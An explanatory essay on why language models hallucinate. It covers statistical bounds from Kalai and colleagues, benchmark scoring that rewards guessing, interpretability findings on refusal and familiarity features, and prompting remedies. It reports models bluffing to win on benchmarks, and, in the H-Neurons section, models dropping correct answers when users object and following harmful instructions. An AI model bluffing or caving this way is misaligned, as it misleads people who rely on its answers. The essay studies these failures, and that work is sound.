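To test the weaker claim, researchers need to ask a model pairs of questions that are equally hard but differ in how familiar their answers are. They need to ask each question many times, in several wordings, and record which wrong answers the model gives. A model that gets the altered bat-and-ball puzzle wrong is parroting if it nearly always says 5 cents, the answer to the original puzzle, but is simply bad at arithmetic if it says 3 cents or 20 cents just as often.

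## Why does training produce false statements?

Models copy some falsehoods from their training text, but cleaning the text would not stop them from making up others, such as people's birthdays. Kalai and colleagues (preprint 2025, *Nature* 2026) prove that a model pretrained on entirely true text will still produce false statements if it learns to match that text well. They also argue that post-training doesn't fix the problem, because popular tests reward guessing.

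*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) illustrates the conflict between prediction and truth with a post about what a woman called Alexa Wilkins ate for lunch last Tuesday. A phone keyboard that suggests words should treat such sentences as likely, because people write a lot of them. But one that a model makes up will almost certainly be false. Pretraining makes a model good at prediction, and people then use the same probabilities to generate text.

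The proof by Kalai and colleagues applies to any model that matches the training text, however it generates its output. Writing one token at a time, with no way to go back after producing "She was born on", is therefore not enough to explain why models make false statements. Kalai and colleagues point out that people also produce one word at a time. The logarithm of a document's probability is the sum of the logarithms of its tokens' probabilities, so training a model to predict tokens is the same as training it to predict whole documents.

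### Writing is harder than judging

The proof compares writing an answer with judging whether a given answer is valid. Any language model can be used to judge answers, because it assigns a probability to each one. We accept an answer if its probability is above a threshold and reject it otherwise. "Greetings. How can I help?" would pass, and "Greatings. How kan eye help?" would not.

Kalai and colleagues call this task Is-It-Valid, or IIV. Half of the test cases are valid answers from the training text, and the other half are false answers picked at random, so tossing a coin would give an error rate of 50%. Theorem 1 in the preprint is:

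err ≥ 2 · err_IIV − max|V_c| / min|E_c| − δ

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| c, r | A prompt and a response |
| μ(c) | How often prompt c occurs |
| V_c, E_c | The valid and the false responses to c; the bars in \|V_c\| and \|E_c\| mean the number of them |
| p(r \| c) | How often r follows c in the training text |
| p̂(r \| c) | The probability that the model gives to r after c |
| err | How often the model writes a false response: the sum of μ(c) · p̂(r \| c) over all false responses |
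| err_IIV | How often the model is wrong as a judge, if we accept r when p̂(r \| c) is above 1/min\|E_c\| |
| δ | For responses above that threshold, the gap between how often the model writes them and how often they occur in the training text |

So the error rate in writing is at least twice the error rate in judging, minus two corrections. For birthdays, the first correction is 2/364, or about 0.5%, because each person has two valid responses, the right date and "I don't know", and 364 wrong dates. A yes-or-no question has only one wrong answer, which makes the correction too large for the theorem to give a useful lower bound. Kalai and colleagues prove a separate result for multiple-choice questions.

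The second correction, δ, measures calibration, and pretraining tends to make it small. Suppose a model writes its high-probability responses more often than they occur in real text. Lowering all their probabilities slightly, and raising the rest to compensate, would reduce the training penalty. Training adjusts the model to reduce this penalty, so a model flexible enough to make the change should end up with δ near zero.

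For example, suppose a model spreads its probability evenly over 365 dates when asked for birthdays that never appear in the training text. Each date gets 1/365, which is just below the threshold of 1/364, so the judge rejects every date. This is a mistake only for the true dates, so err_IIV is 50%. No date is above the threshold, so δ is zero. The theorem therefore puts the model's error rate at 99.45% or more, and the actual rate is 364/365, or 99.73%.

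In the proof, K is the smallest number of false responses to any prompt and k is the largest number of valid responses to any prompt, so the threshold is 1/K.

1. Above the threshold, the judge's mistakes are false responses that it accepts. Each makes up at most μ(c)/2K of the test, because the false half of the test is spread over at least K responses per prompt. But the model writes that response with a probability of more than μ(c)/K. Its writing errors here are at least twice its judging errors.
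2. Below the threshold, the judge's mistakes are valid responses that it rejects. Twice their share of the test is their share of the training text. Call this share b.
3. The model writes low-probability responses about as often as they occur in the training text, so they make up at least b − δ of its output.
4. At most k of these responses per prompt are valid, each with a probability of 1/K or less. They account for at most k/K of the output, and the remaining b − δ − k/K or more is false.
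5. Adding the errors above and below the threshold gives the theorem.

Step 3 explains why some models can make no errors. A model that always answers "I don't know" never states a falsehood, and neither does one that only recites true training text. Both are bad at prediction, so δ is large enough to cancel the bound. For the first model, δ is close to 1 if the training text seldom contains "I don't know". For the second, it is roughly the share of true statements missing from the training text.

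### Facts without a pattern

A model will be bad at telling true statements from false ones when the facts follow no rule. In their summary for OpenAI, Kalai and colleagues compare labelling photos of pets as cats or dogs with labelling them by the pet's birthday. An algorithm can learn to tell cats from dogs with enough examples, but no algorithm can learn to identify birthdays this way, because one pet's birthday gives no information about another's.

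Kalai and colleagues use the singleton rate, sr, to estimate how many such facts a model will lack. This rate is the number of prompts that appear with an answer exactly once in the training data, divided by the number of training examples, N. Suppose the data has ten statements about birthdays, eight of them about Marie Curie and one each about two librarians. The singleton rate is 2/10, or 20%, even though two of the three people appear only once.

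The idea comes from Alan Turing's estimate of "missing mass", which I. J. Good published in 1953. If you catch 100 butterflies and 20 of them belong to species that you caught only once, the chance that the next butterfly is a new species is about 20%. Suppose you shuffle the 100 butterflies and look at the last one. Its species is missing from the other 99 only if it is one of those 20, and the chance of that is 20/100. In the same way, the share of statements that appear only once estimates roughly how often a new statement will concern a fact that the model has never seen.

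Theorem 3 in the *Nature* version (Theorem 2 in the preprint) turns this into a bound. It assumes that each question has one correct answer, drawn at random and independently of the others. Then, with a probability of at least 99%, any training method produces a model with

err ≥ sr − 2/min|E_c| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ.

The full proof in *Nature*'s supplement relies on the fact that training can't depend on the answers to questions that never came up. We can therefore treat those answers as if they were chosen at random after training. Any rule the judge uses will then be wrong about these questions half the time on average. Doubling the resulting error gives the share of unseen questions, which Kalai and colleagues estimate with the singleton rate. The third term covers the error in that estimate and other bad luck in the sample.

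If 20% of a billion statements about birthdays concern people who appear only once, the second and third terms are about half a percentage point each. The model must then give a false date at least 18.9% minus δ of the time. With only 10,000 statements, the third term alone is 90 percentage points, which makes the bound useless. Training sets are large enough that this problem doesn't matter much.

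The bound is also nearly the best possible. A method that memorizes every birthday it has seen and spreads its guesses evenly for everyone else is perfectly calibrated, and with the same billion statements its error rate is at most 19.99%.

That method also shows that a model with a perfect memory would still make errors, but about people who never appeared in its training data. It would know the birthday of a librarian who appeared once in a local newspaper. The singletons only indicate how many errors to expect, so the usual summary of the result, that models hallucinate facts they have seen only once, isn't quite right. Real models also forget things they have seen once, but the theorem doesn't depend on that.

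The 20% is a share of questions, and it applies only if people ask about subjects in the same proportions as the training text covers them. A user who asks only about Curie may never see a false date, but a local historian who asks about librarians will see one in far more than 20% of answers.

There are only about 200 country capitals, and web text mentions each one many times, so their singleton rate is practically zero. The bound therefore gives no statistical reason for a calibrated model to get them wrong, though the model still might.

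More training text would not necessarily remove the singletons. Kalai and Vempala note that in many collections a constant share of items appears exactly once even as the collection grows, because new text mentions new people. *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (Miao and Kearns, 2025), a follow-up with experiments, focuses on the singleton rate and calibration because researchers can control both through the training data more easily than they can control the error rate in judging validity.

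### Facts that the model has seen

Invented references need a different explanation. Authors advertise their papers, so a title tends to appear on a CV, a university page and several indexes, and in other papers. Kalai and Vempala conclude that few titles appear only once and that calibration does not force a model to invent them. They didn't count how often titles appear, but the argument is plausible except for very recent papers.

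The likelier cause is what Kalai and colleagues call a poor model. Either no setting of the weights could capture the concept, or some setting could, but training didn't find it. Their clearest example is the trigram model, common in the 1980s and 1990s, which chose each word from the two before it. Suppose a sentence about a woman should end in "out of her mind" and an otherwise identical one about a man in "out of his mind". After "out of", the model has to treat them alike and will be wrong half the time, no matter how much text it trains on. Letter counting is a milder case. DeepSeek-V3 miscounted the Ds in DEEPSEEK, while DeepSeek-R1 spelled the word out and got it right, although the two presumably had similar training data.

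Kalai and Vempala suggest that models produce false references because their capacity is limited. A model may have far more weights than there are academic papers, but those weights also have to store everything else it learned. It may therefore learn what genetics titles look like without memorizing all of them. If so, looking up references in a database should help even if the database contains only the training text.

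Kalai and colleagues list three further causes: models copy errors from their training text, they are asked questions unlike anything in it, and some problems are too hard to compute. For example, the theorem implies that a calibrated model asked to decrypt a securely encrypted message without the key will nearly always give a false answer, unless it can break the encryption.

The singleton argument doesn't explain why models misreport documents in their prompts. Kalai and Vempala see no statistical reason why such errors must occur, because a program could compare the output with the document and filter out the mistakes. If a summary misstates who took a lie detector test, the model or the checking has failed, and better systems could avoid the error.

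### Why guessing survives post-training

Post-training doesn't have to preserve calibration, so it could teach a model to say "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues argue that most tests reward guessing instead. Suppose a test gives one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or a blank. A model with a chance q of being right scores q points on average by answering and zero by abstaining, so answering is better whenever q is above zero. Even a random guess at a birthday scores 1/365 of a point on average, so a model that guesses 10,000 unknown birthdays will gain about 27 points and make about 9,973 false statements.

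Kalai and colleagues show how this affects scores on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The last row of the table subtracts a point for each wrong answer:

| Per 100 questions | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 22 | 24 |
| Wrong | 26 | 75 |
| No answer | 52 | 1 |
| Right minus wrong | −4 | −51 |

The older model, o4-mini, scores two points higher on accuracy but gives nearly three times as many wrong answers. The two models differ in other ways, so we can't attribute the whole gap to guessing, but a developer who compared only their accuracy would choose the model that is worse for most purposes.

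Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential benchmarks in 2025 and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". They took most of the ten from two well-known leaderboards and added SWE-bench, a programming test, and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions.

The exception was WildBench, in which language models grade replies to real users on a scale of 1 to 10. Even there, a reply that doesn't help the user gets 3 or 4, while a fair reply with factual errors gets 5 or 6, so "I don't know" could score below a hallucination. Several of the other tests also use language models as graders, which sometimes mark long wrong answers as correct and so further reward bluffing.

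Ten benchmarks are a small sample, and some tests reward abstention. One bias test includes a question about which of two people, described only by their religion, probably planted a bomb. The correct answer is that nobody can tell. The net score on AA-Omniscience, a benchmark released after the preprint, also penalises wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues would reply that a few such tests can't outweigh the many that reward guessing.

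Their remedy is to change the scoring of the main benchmarks and state the rule in each question. With a confidence threshold t, a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. A model with a chance q of being right then expects

q − (1 − q) · t/(1 − t),

which is positive only if q is above t. At a threshold of 50% the penalty is 1 point, at 75% it is 3 (the preprint prints 2, apparently by mistake) and at 90% it is 9. A model that is 80% sure should answer under the first two rules and abstain under the third.

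The arithmetic about guessing is beyond dispute, but the claim that benchmarks make hallucination persist is less certain. A benchmark doesn't change a model's weights, and Kalai and colleagues accept that evaluations do not cause hallucinations directly. Benchmark scores affect models through developers, who may choose the higher-scoring version of a model or use the same kind of scoring as a reward in reinforcement learning. But developers can reward abstention instead.

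Developers evidently respond differently to the incentive. On AA-Omniscience, Claude Fable 5.1 guesses far more readily than Gemini 4 Argon, although Google and Anthropic compete on much the same leaderboards. The scoring can't explain that difference, but it may still explain why Fable guesses so often. Researchers would have to train otherwise identical models under the two scoring rules to find out.

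### Is hallucination inevitable?

If calibrated models must make errors, it might seem that hallucination can't be avoided. Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, argue for this conclusion on entirely different grounds. Their proof uses diagonalisation, the method by which Georg Cantor showed that some infinite sets are larger than others. List every version of every model in some collection, together with every possible question, and write down the answers:

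| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | **4** | 7 | 7 |
| Model 2 | 4 | **9** | 2 |
| Model 3 | 5 | 9 | **2** |
| The "truth" | 5 | 10 | 3 |

We then define the correct answers by adding 1 to each number on the diagonal, so model 1 is wrong about question 1, model 2 about question 2, and so on. A slightly stronger version makes the correct answer to question n differ from the answers of models 1 through n, so every model is wrong about infinitely many questions.

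The construction is valid, but it defines the true answers so that every model gets something wrong, whereas real facts, such as the capital of France, don't depend on what models answer. The proof shows that no model could be right in every conceivable world, but a model could still be right about everything we ask it in this one. Xu and colleagues reply that their formal world is part of the real one, and that the result matters for anyone who uses a model as a general problem solver. That is fair for computing problems, where people may ask for almost any function, but it has little bearing on facts such as birthdays.

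A model can be wrong about infinitely many questions and still rarely be wrong. Similarly, there are infinitely many square numbers, but they become so rare that a random 20-digit number is almost never one. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) takes this side of the dispute.

Cossio concludes from the same proof that no prompting technique can fully eliminate hallucination. This follows because a model with a fixed prompt is also a computable function, so the proof covers it. The proof also covers a model connected to a search engine with a fixed set of documents. Cossio treats the theorem as a reason to rely on outside help such as retrieval, but the proof shows no advantage for retrieval unless the documents happen to contain the answers.

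The proof also depends on counting "I don't know" as a hallucination. Without that rule, a counterexample is easy to build. Kalai and colleagues describe a program that answers a fixed set of questions, such as the chemical symbol for gold, from a database, does sums with a calculator, and otherwise answers "I don't know". This program never hallucinates, but it is badly calibrated as a model of text, as their theorem requires.

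Kalai and Vempala explicitly warn against reading their title, *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, as another claim that hallucination is inevitable. Their claim is about calibrated models. Post-training can reduce hallucinations but makes the model less calibrated, and they think developers already make this trade.

The harder problem is how much a model can answer without making mistakes. *Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability* (2026) frames the problem this way because a system that abstains on everything trivially avoids hallucination. The database program avoids it almost as easily, since it can't write a biography or explain a contract. On SimpleQA, gpt-5-thinking-mini declined more than half the questions and still answered 26% of all questions incorrectly, so it didn't always abstain when it should have.

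Even a small model can abstain when it should. A small model that has learned no Māori can decline every question in Māori, while one that has learned a little has to determine which questions it can answer. Kalai and colleagues use this example to argue that calibration takes much less computation than accuracy.

### How realistic are the assumptions?

The theorems assume that the training text contains no errors and that each fact can be written in only one way. Real text does contain errors, but these strengthen the result because they give a model more falsehoods to learn. The same date may also appear as "9 October", "October 9th" or "9/10", and Kalai and colleagues expect this variety to produce more hallucinations.

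The bound assumes that answers are random and independent, so it could be too high for some facts. Birthdays fit this assumption well, but birthplaces do not, because a surname or an employer often gives a hint. Kalai and Vempala make the same point about lunch. A model could learn the habits of people who eat the same thing every day, and would then hallucinate less about their lunches.

Calibration is the assumption that most needs evidence. The argument that pretraining makes δ small is convincing for a model that has minimized its training loss, but the GPT-4 charts that Kalai and colleagues reprint cover only multiple-choice questions, which are quite different from free text about birthdays. Miscalibration doesn't by itself prevent errors, either. A model that gives 12 May as the birthday of everyone it doesn't know is very badly calibrated, so the theorem sets no minimum for its errors,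 but it is still wrong 364 times in 365.

The bound also applies only to pretrained models, while nearly everyone uses post-trained models. It helps explain why models come to invent dates, but we can't use it to estimate how often a current chatbot will do so.

### What wording can't supply

The argument used to prove Theorem 3 also applies to prompts. If a person's birthday never appeared in the training text, the model's weights don't depend on the date, and neither does anything the model computes from those weights and a prompt that doesn't contain it. Any date the model gives therefore has a 1-in-365 chance of being right, even if the prompt tells it to be accurate, to think carefully or to answer as an expert archivist.

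The wording of a prompt can still move probability from the dates to "I don't know", which is the purpose of stating a scoring rule. It can also help when the model has the information but uses it badly. If the model has half learned the title of a well-known paper, a more specific question may be enough for it to produce the title correctly.

Asking a model to abstain doesn't always work either. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to give a date only if it knew, but it gave three different wrong dates.

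## What happens inside a model when it makes something up?

Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight model Anthropic released in October 2024, declines to say which sport Michael Batkin plays because it can't find a record of such a person. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, it names a famous one that he didn't write. Researchers have traced part of the difference to how familiar the two names are to the model.

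### Reading and changing a model's activity

Before a model computes the probabilities for the next token, it passes the text through a series of layers. Each layer updates every token's hidden state, which is a list of numbers. Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, has 28 layers and 2,048 numbers in each list. Attention heads move information from one token's list to another's, and units called neurons process each list separately.

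Nobody assigned these numbers a meaning, so researchers have to work out what they represent. They can train a probe, like the one that found the Othello board, to predict something from the hidden state. They can also train a second network to break the hidden state down into "features", many of which match recognisable ideas such as sports or apologies.

Both methods only find correlations, which can mislead. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, Kazei (2026) put 784 questions to Qwen3-1.7B. The model declined to answer 147, all about events after its training data ended. Nearly all such questions mention a year, so a probe that appears to detect ignorance could be detecting only a date. Compared with predictions based on the question alone, adding the model's hidden state improved predictions of whether it would decline or give a wrong answer by 7.4 percentage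 points, but barely improved predictions of whether an answer would be correct.

To show that some activity causes an answer, researchers have to change the activity and see whether the answer changes. They can switch off particular neurons or attention heads, or steer the model by adding αd to a hidden state, where d is a direction that represents a feature such as "unfamiliar name" and α sets the size of the change.

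### Declining by default

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) built a substitute for Claude 3.5 Haiku that uses 30 million features and is easier to interpret. They mapped how the features influenced one another on particular prompts, then tested their explanations by changing activity inside the real model.

Haiku completes "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" with "Pickleball" when it is just continuing text, but declines to answer when it is acting as an assistant. Lindsey and colleagues found that a group of "can't answer" features produces this refusal. The chat format itself switches these features on, so declining is the default, and features for unfamiliar names strengthen it. A question about Michael Jordan activates features for known people and known answers, which suppress the "can't answer" group, and the model replies "Basketball".

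When the researchers activated the known-answer features during the Batkin question, the model named a seemingly random sport, in one case chess. When they suppressed those features during the Jordan question, the model sometimes gave replies such as "Underspecified". But activating the unfamiliar-name features did not make it decline the Jordan question, and the changes that worked were much larger than the model's normal activity. The explanation is probably right but leaves out part of the mechanism.

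Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, had already found something similar in three open models, Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. They asked the models for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted an entity as known if a model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if the model got every fact wrong. In Gemma 2 2B, one feature responded to "Michael Jordan" and *12 Angry Men*, and another to "Michael Joordan" and *20 Angry Men*.

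Steering Gemma 2 2B with the unknown-entity feature made it decline nearly all of 100 questions about unknown entities. Removing that feature's direction from the weights made refusals much rarer. Steering with the known-entity feature reduced refusals only slightly, but it led the model to make up facts about a nonexistent player called Wilson Brown. The effects were weaker in the two larger models. The vectors added during steering were also about twice the size of the hidden state, so we can't tell how much the features matter at ordinary strength.

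Ferrando and colleagues found these features in the pretrained version of Gemma, but the same features also controlled refusals in the chat version. Post-training seems to have connected refusal to a familiarity signal already present in the model. The unknown-entity feature also affects recall by reducing attention to the name in the later heads that normally retrieve facts about the entity.

### Familiar names, missing facts

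A model's familiarity with a name is a poor guide to whether it knows a particular fact about that person. When Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku for a paper by Karpathy, it named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", which he did not write. It declined when they asked for a paper by Josh Batson, a less well-known researcher on their team.

The known-answer features were inactive for Batson but weakly active for Karpathy. When the researchers suppressed these features strongly enough, the model declined the Karpathy question too. Karpathy's name seems to have been familiar enough to switch off the default refusal, although the model could not reliably produce a correct title. With the refusal off, a well-known paper in his field was a reasonable guess.

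This is a single case, and Lindsey and colleagues say their method gives satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they try. They published the successes, so we don't know how many hallucinations start this way.

*Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (Brzezinka, 2026), a Polish study, found the same gap between familiarity and knowledge on a larger scale. Brzezinka asked four Bielik models about 42 famous athletes, 42 obscure ones and 42 who don't exist. Before the models produced any tokens, their activity separated the famous names from the made-up ones almost perfectly, with AUROC scores between 0.95 and 1.00. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen famous name ranks above a randomly chosen made-up one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

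The models were much worse at describing the famous athletes:

| Model size (weights) | Correct under strict marking, out of 42 | Correct under lenient marking, out of 42 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 0 | 6 |
| 4.5 billion | 2 | 16 |
| 7 billion | 10 | 24 |
| 11 billion | 19 | 33 |

Strict marking required five correct answers out of five and could fail an answer for being cut short, so the lenient figures are probably fairer. Even so, the smallest model could tell a famous athlete from an invented one but gave wrong answers about most of the famous ones.

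The familiarity signal also had almost no effect on whether the Bielik models answered. In 2,520 replies, two-thirds about obscure or nonexistent athletes, the models declined twice and hedged once. Gemma's developers had included examples of refusals in its post-training. A model apparently needs such training before it will decline to answer questions about unfamiliar names.

### Too little, too late

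Even models that often decline can answer when their own activity indicates that they shouldn't. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, studied this in ten models with 3 to 14 billion weights. Their unanswerable questions included some with no definite answer and others for which the supplied text lacked the necessary information. Just before each reply, they computed

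Δ = (highest score of any token that begins an answer) − (highest score of any token that begins a refusal).

The scores are the raw values that the model turns into probabilities. If Δ is positive, the model tends to answer. In 97.6% of cases, the sign of Δ matched what the model then did. Δ was usually lower for unanswerable questions, but it was still positive for 11% (Qwen 3.5 9B) to 41% (Gemma 3 4B) of them.

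Nguyen and colleagues then identified the attention heads and other components that affect Δ most, typically about 5% of the total. The ones that favour answering tend to be in earlier layers. On questions that the model ends up declining, Δ keeps rising through about 80% of the layers and then falls sharply. The late drop is too small to stop the model from answering the questions it gets wrong.

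When the researchers strengthened the components that favour refusing to answer, wrong answers to unanswerable questions fell from 29.6% to 19.7%, but wrong refusals of answerable questions rose from 32.0% to 41.5%. Even when they multiplied the components' output by 1,000, the models still leaned towards answering some unanswerable questions.

A small separate classifier that read the same components' contributions one by one did better, wrongly declining only 12.7% of answerable questions. It also improved decisions in two larger models, Gemma 3 27B and Qwen 3.5 35B. A model evidently loses useful information when it adds these contributions together. The study covers only unanswerable questions, though, so it doesn't explain why a model gives the wrong answer to a question that has a right one.

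Kazei's steering experiments are a reason to be cautious about measurements of the first token. Steering Qwen3-1.7B towards refusal made all its replies begin like refusals, typically with "As", but only about a third went on to decline. The rest gave an answer. Forcing the model to start with the same words, without changing its hidden state, produced refusals at the same rate. Nguyen and colleagues' figures for strengthened components also depend on the first token. They checked that Δ predicts full replies in normal use, but Δ may predict steered replies less well.

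Pushing the opposite way along the direction turned most of Qwen's refusals into false answers and left its correct answers intact. The direction therefore seems to control how a reply begins, not what the model can recall.

### Are there hallucination neurons?

Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *H-Neurons*, looked for individual neurons linked to false answers in six models with 4 to 70 billion weights:

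1. They asked each model trivia questions ten times and kept 1,000 that it always got right and 1,000 that it always got wrong.
2. They measured how much each neuron contributed while the model produced the words of the answer.
3. They trained a classifier to recognise false answers from these measurements, with a penalty that forced it to ignore nearly all the neurons.

The classifiers used between 1 and 35 of every 100,000 neurons. In Llama 3.3 70B, a classifier using the chosen neurons identified false trivia answers with 82.7% accuracy, compared with 68.4% for one using the same number of random neurons. For questions about things that don't exist, the figures were 96.7% and 69.6%. In Llama 3.1 8B, however, the chosen neurons gave 43.1% accuracy on such questions, below the 50.6% for random neurons.

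Amplifying the neurons generally made models more compliant. They were more likely to accept a question's false premise (such as that cats have feathers), abandon a correct answer when a user objected, and follow harmful instructions. Gao and colleagues conclude that the neurons promote "over-compliance", and that hallucination is one form of it. That is plausible, since a model can comply with a question by making up an answer. But these experiments measured compliance, so they don't show that switching off the neurons would make a model's facts more accurate.

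The classifiers also worked on the pretrained versions of the models, and post-training changed the chosen neurons relatively little. These findings fit the argument by Kalai and colleagues that pretraining produces errors for statistical reasons, but they don't test it directly.

Two follow-ups cast doubt on the idea of a general hallucination mechanism. In *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, Vaddi and Vaddi (2026) repeated the method in six domains with five small models. Classifiers had an average AUROC of 0.783 in the domain they were trained on but only 0.563 in the others. The poor transfer may partly reflect the choice of tasks. Some involved labeling the sentiment of financial news or finding security flaws in code, and few people would call a wrong label a hallucination. Gao and colleagues had found that their classifiers carried over fairly well from trivia to biomedical questions.

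In *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026) tested two models with 4 billion weights. The neurons again predicted false answers, but 19 of the 22 that the classifier selected in one model were strongly correlated with neurons it had not selected, so a different set could have predicted them about as well.

Switching off the chosen neurons reduced accuracy on trivia from 49.6% to 47.2%. We might expect accuracy to rise if the neurons caused false answers, but the scoring counted refusals as wrong, so the model may have declined to answer more often. The effect was small, since switching off random neurons from the same layers also reduced accuracy, to 48.2%. The neurons look more useful for detecting hallucination than for controlling it.

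### Wrong answers to questions the model can answer

Sometimes a model gives a false answer even though it can produce the right one, as Claude Opus 4.8 did with the *Seinfeld* episode. In *HACK*, Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) studied such errors in Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Mistral 7B. They found questions that a model answered correctly six times out of six. When they put different introductions before these questions, the models got between 4% and 14% of them wrong.

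Asking for accuracy did not prevent these errors. Llama had correctly given the polar bear as Greenland's national animal, but it answered "Arctic fox" after an instruction to be truthful and meticulously accurate. The instruction may not have caused the error, because error rates were similar with other ordinary introductions, and the new prompts also had one worked example instead of three.

Simhi and colleagues tested whether the right answers were still available inside the models by steering the models' internal activity. They calculated the average difference between the activity behind true answers and the activity behind false ones, then added a multiple of that difference to the models' activity. This corrected 13% to 21% of the errors on trivia questions that a model had earlier answered correctly, but only 5% to 7% on questions it had never got right. The gap suggests that the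 two kinds of error differ inside the model, although steering left most errors of both kinds in place.

A model can also be confident when it makes this kind of mistake. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) chose the confidence threshold that best separated true answers from false ones, and between 10% and 40% of the errors were still above it. In one test of Mistral 7B, about a fifth of the errors began with a token with a probability of at least 0.5. In the post-trained version, about a fifth began with a token at 0.9 or higher. Gemma 2 27B was no better than the 9B version. A model that declined to answer only when its confidence was low would still make these errors.

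### When the prompt contains the falsehood

A user can also cause a hallucination by stating something false in the prompt. *Mechanisms of Prompt-Induced Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (2026) shows this in models that read both text and images. The researchers first asked how many objects were in a picture and kept only the pictures that the model counted correctly. They then asked the model to describe more objects than the picture contained, for example "the four waterlilies" in a picture of three.

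With two to four objects, the models usually gave the true number. With more, they increasingly followed the prompt, in up to 80% to 90% of cases, and one model described 59 cats in a picture of nine. The models were also less confident in their counts of larger groups, which may be why they followed the prompt over the image.

The researchers then disabled the attention heads that did most to carry the false number into the reply. Three heads were enough in Qwen2-VL, and they disabled ten in each of the other two models.

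| Model | False number, before | False number, after | True number, before | True number, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-OneVision 7B | 43% | 1% | 46% | 78% |
| Qwen2-VL 7B | 57% | 3% | 38% | 71% |
| Janus-Pro 7B | 64% | 10% | 31% | 71% |

Disabling random heads in the same layers had little effect. This is unusually strong causal evidence, because the change was specific and the models could still count when asked directly. Disabling the targeted heads also made the models less likely to repeat a false colour from the prompt.

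The most influential heads were in the first layer. The top two were the same in LLaVA-OneVision and Qwen2-VL, which share a language model but process images differently, so the problem probably comes from the language model. A simpler remedy is for the user to ask how many waterlilies there are without suggesting a number.

### What an instruction can change

An instruction such as "If you are not sure, say so" can make a model decline more often, but the model presumably still relies on the same imperfect signals to determine which questions it is unsure about. This is an inference, because these experiments didn't trace the effect of such an instruction.

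Suppose that the instruction lowers Δ by 2 for every question. The numbers here are invented:

| Question | Δ before | Δ after | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marie Curie's birthday | 6 | 4 | Still answers correctly |
| A paper by Karpathy | 3 | 1 | Still makes up a title |
| An obscure fact that the model has | 1.5 | −0.5 | Now declines, though it would have been right |
| An unknown librarian's birthday | 1 | −1 | Now declines, as it should |

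Lowering Δ by 3.5 would also stop the made-up title, but it would block more true answers. Even an instruction that lowered Δ more for the librarian than for Curie would be less reliable for Karpathy, because his name is familiar.

We also don't know how well this account fits the leading models of late 2026. Apart from Haiku, whose size Anthropic hasn't published, most of the models in these studies have fewer than 15 billion weights. Ferrando and colleagues found that steering had weaker effects on the larger models they tried, and Gao and colleagues found that amplifying neurons changed larger models less. Stronger models may separate familiar names from known facts more reliably, but testing that would require access to their internal activity, which outside researchers generally don't have.

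## How much do better prompts help?

Telling a model to decline when it is unsure can prevent many false answers, but only if the model can tell which answers are doubtful. Suppose a model gets 100 questions. It has a 95% chance of being right on 50 of them, a 60% chance on 30 and a 20% chance on the other 20. This table shows the expected results:

| Rule for answering | Answered | Right | Wrong |
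|---|---|---|---|
| Answer everything | 100 | 69.5 | 30.5 |
| Answer if the chance is above 50% | 80 | 65.5 | 14.5 |
| Answer if the chance is above 75% | 50 | 47.5 | 2.5 |
| Answer above 75%, but the model mistakes its 60% chances for 90% | 80 | 65.5 | 14.5 |

The 50% threshold is worth using, since it prevents 16 wrong answers and loses only 4 right ones. Raising it to 75% prevents another 12 wrong answers but loses 18 more right ones, which is worthwhile only if mistakes are serious. With a one-point penalty for each wrong answer, the lower threshold scores better, by 51 to 45. If the penalty is three points, the higher threshold does, by 40 to 22.

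In the last row, the model follows the strict rule but overestimates its chances, so it makes as many mistakes as it would under the lenient rule.

Adding information to the prompt can reduce errors even when the model still answers every question. If documents raise the model's chance of answering each of the 20 hardest questions correctly from 20% to 95%, wrong answers fall from 30.5 to 15.5 and right answers rise from 69.5 to 84.5. A prompt that only makes replies sound more expert still leaves 30.5 wrong answers, which readers may be more likely to believe.

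A prompting technique may add information, move the threshold or just change the tone. Some do more than one of these, and a few do something else, such as dividing up the work.

### Stating the scoring rule

In February 2026, Kalai and colleagues tested their proposal to state the scoring rule in each question. They ran four leading models from 2025 on the 4,326 questions in SimpleQA, one of which is about the years when the Mexican general Santa Anna was vice president.

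Their rule gave partial credit for abstaining instead of deducting points for mistakes. Half a point for "I don't know" creates the same incentive as a one-point penalty for a wrong answer.

They also tested a consistency check:

1. The model answers the question twice, independently.
2. The same model reads both answers and judges whether they agree.
3. If they agree, the system returns the first answer. Otherwise it returns "I don't know".

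The table shows the average score per question when a right answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses one and an abstention scores zero.

| Model | Question alone | Rule stated | Check only | Rule and check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.43 | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.28 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.02 | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

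Stating the rule helped all four models. The rule contains no facts about Mexican vice presidents, so it must have worked mainly by moving the threshold. GPT-5 gained 13 points per 100 questions from the rule and another 12 when Kalai and colleagues added the check.

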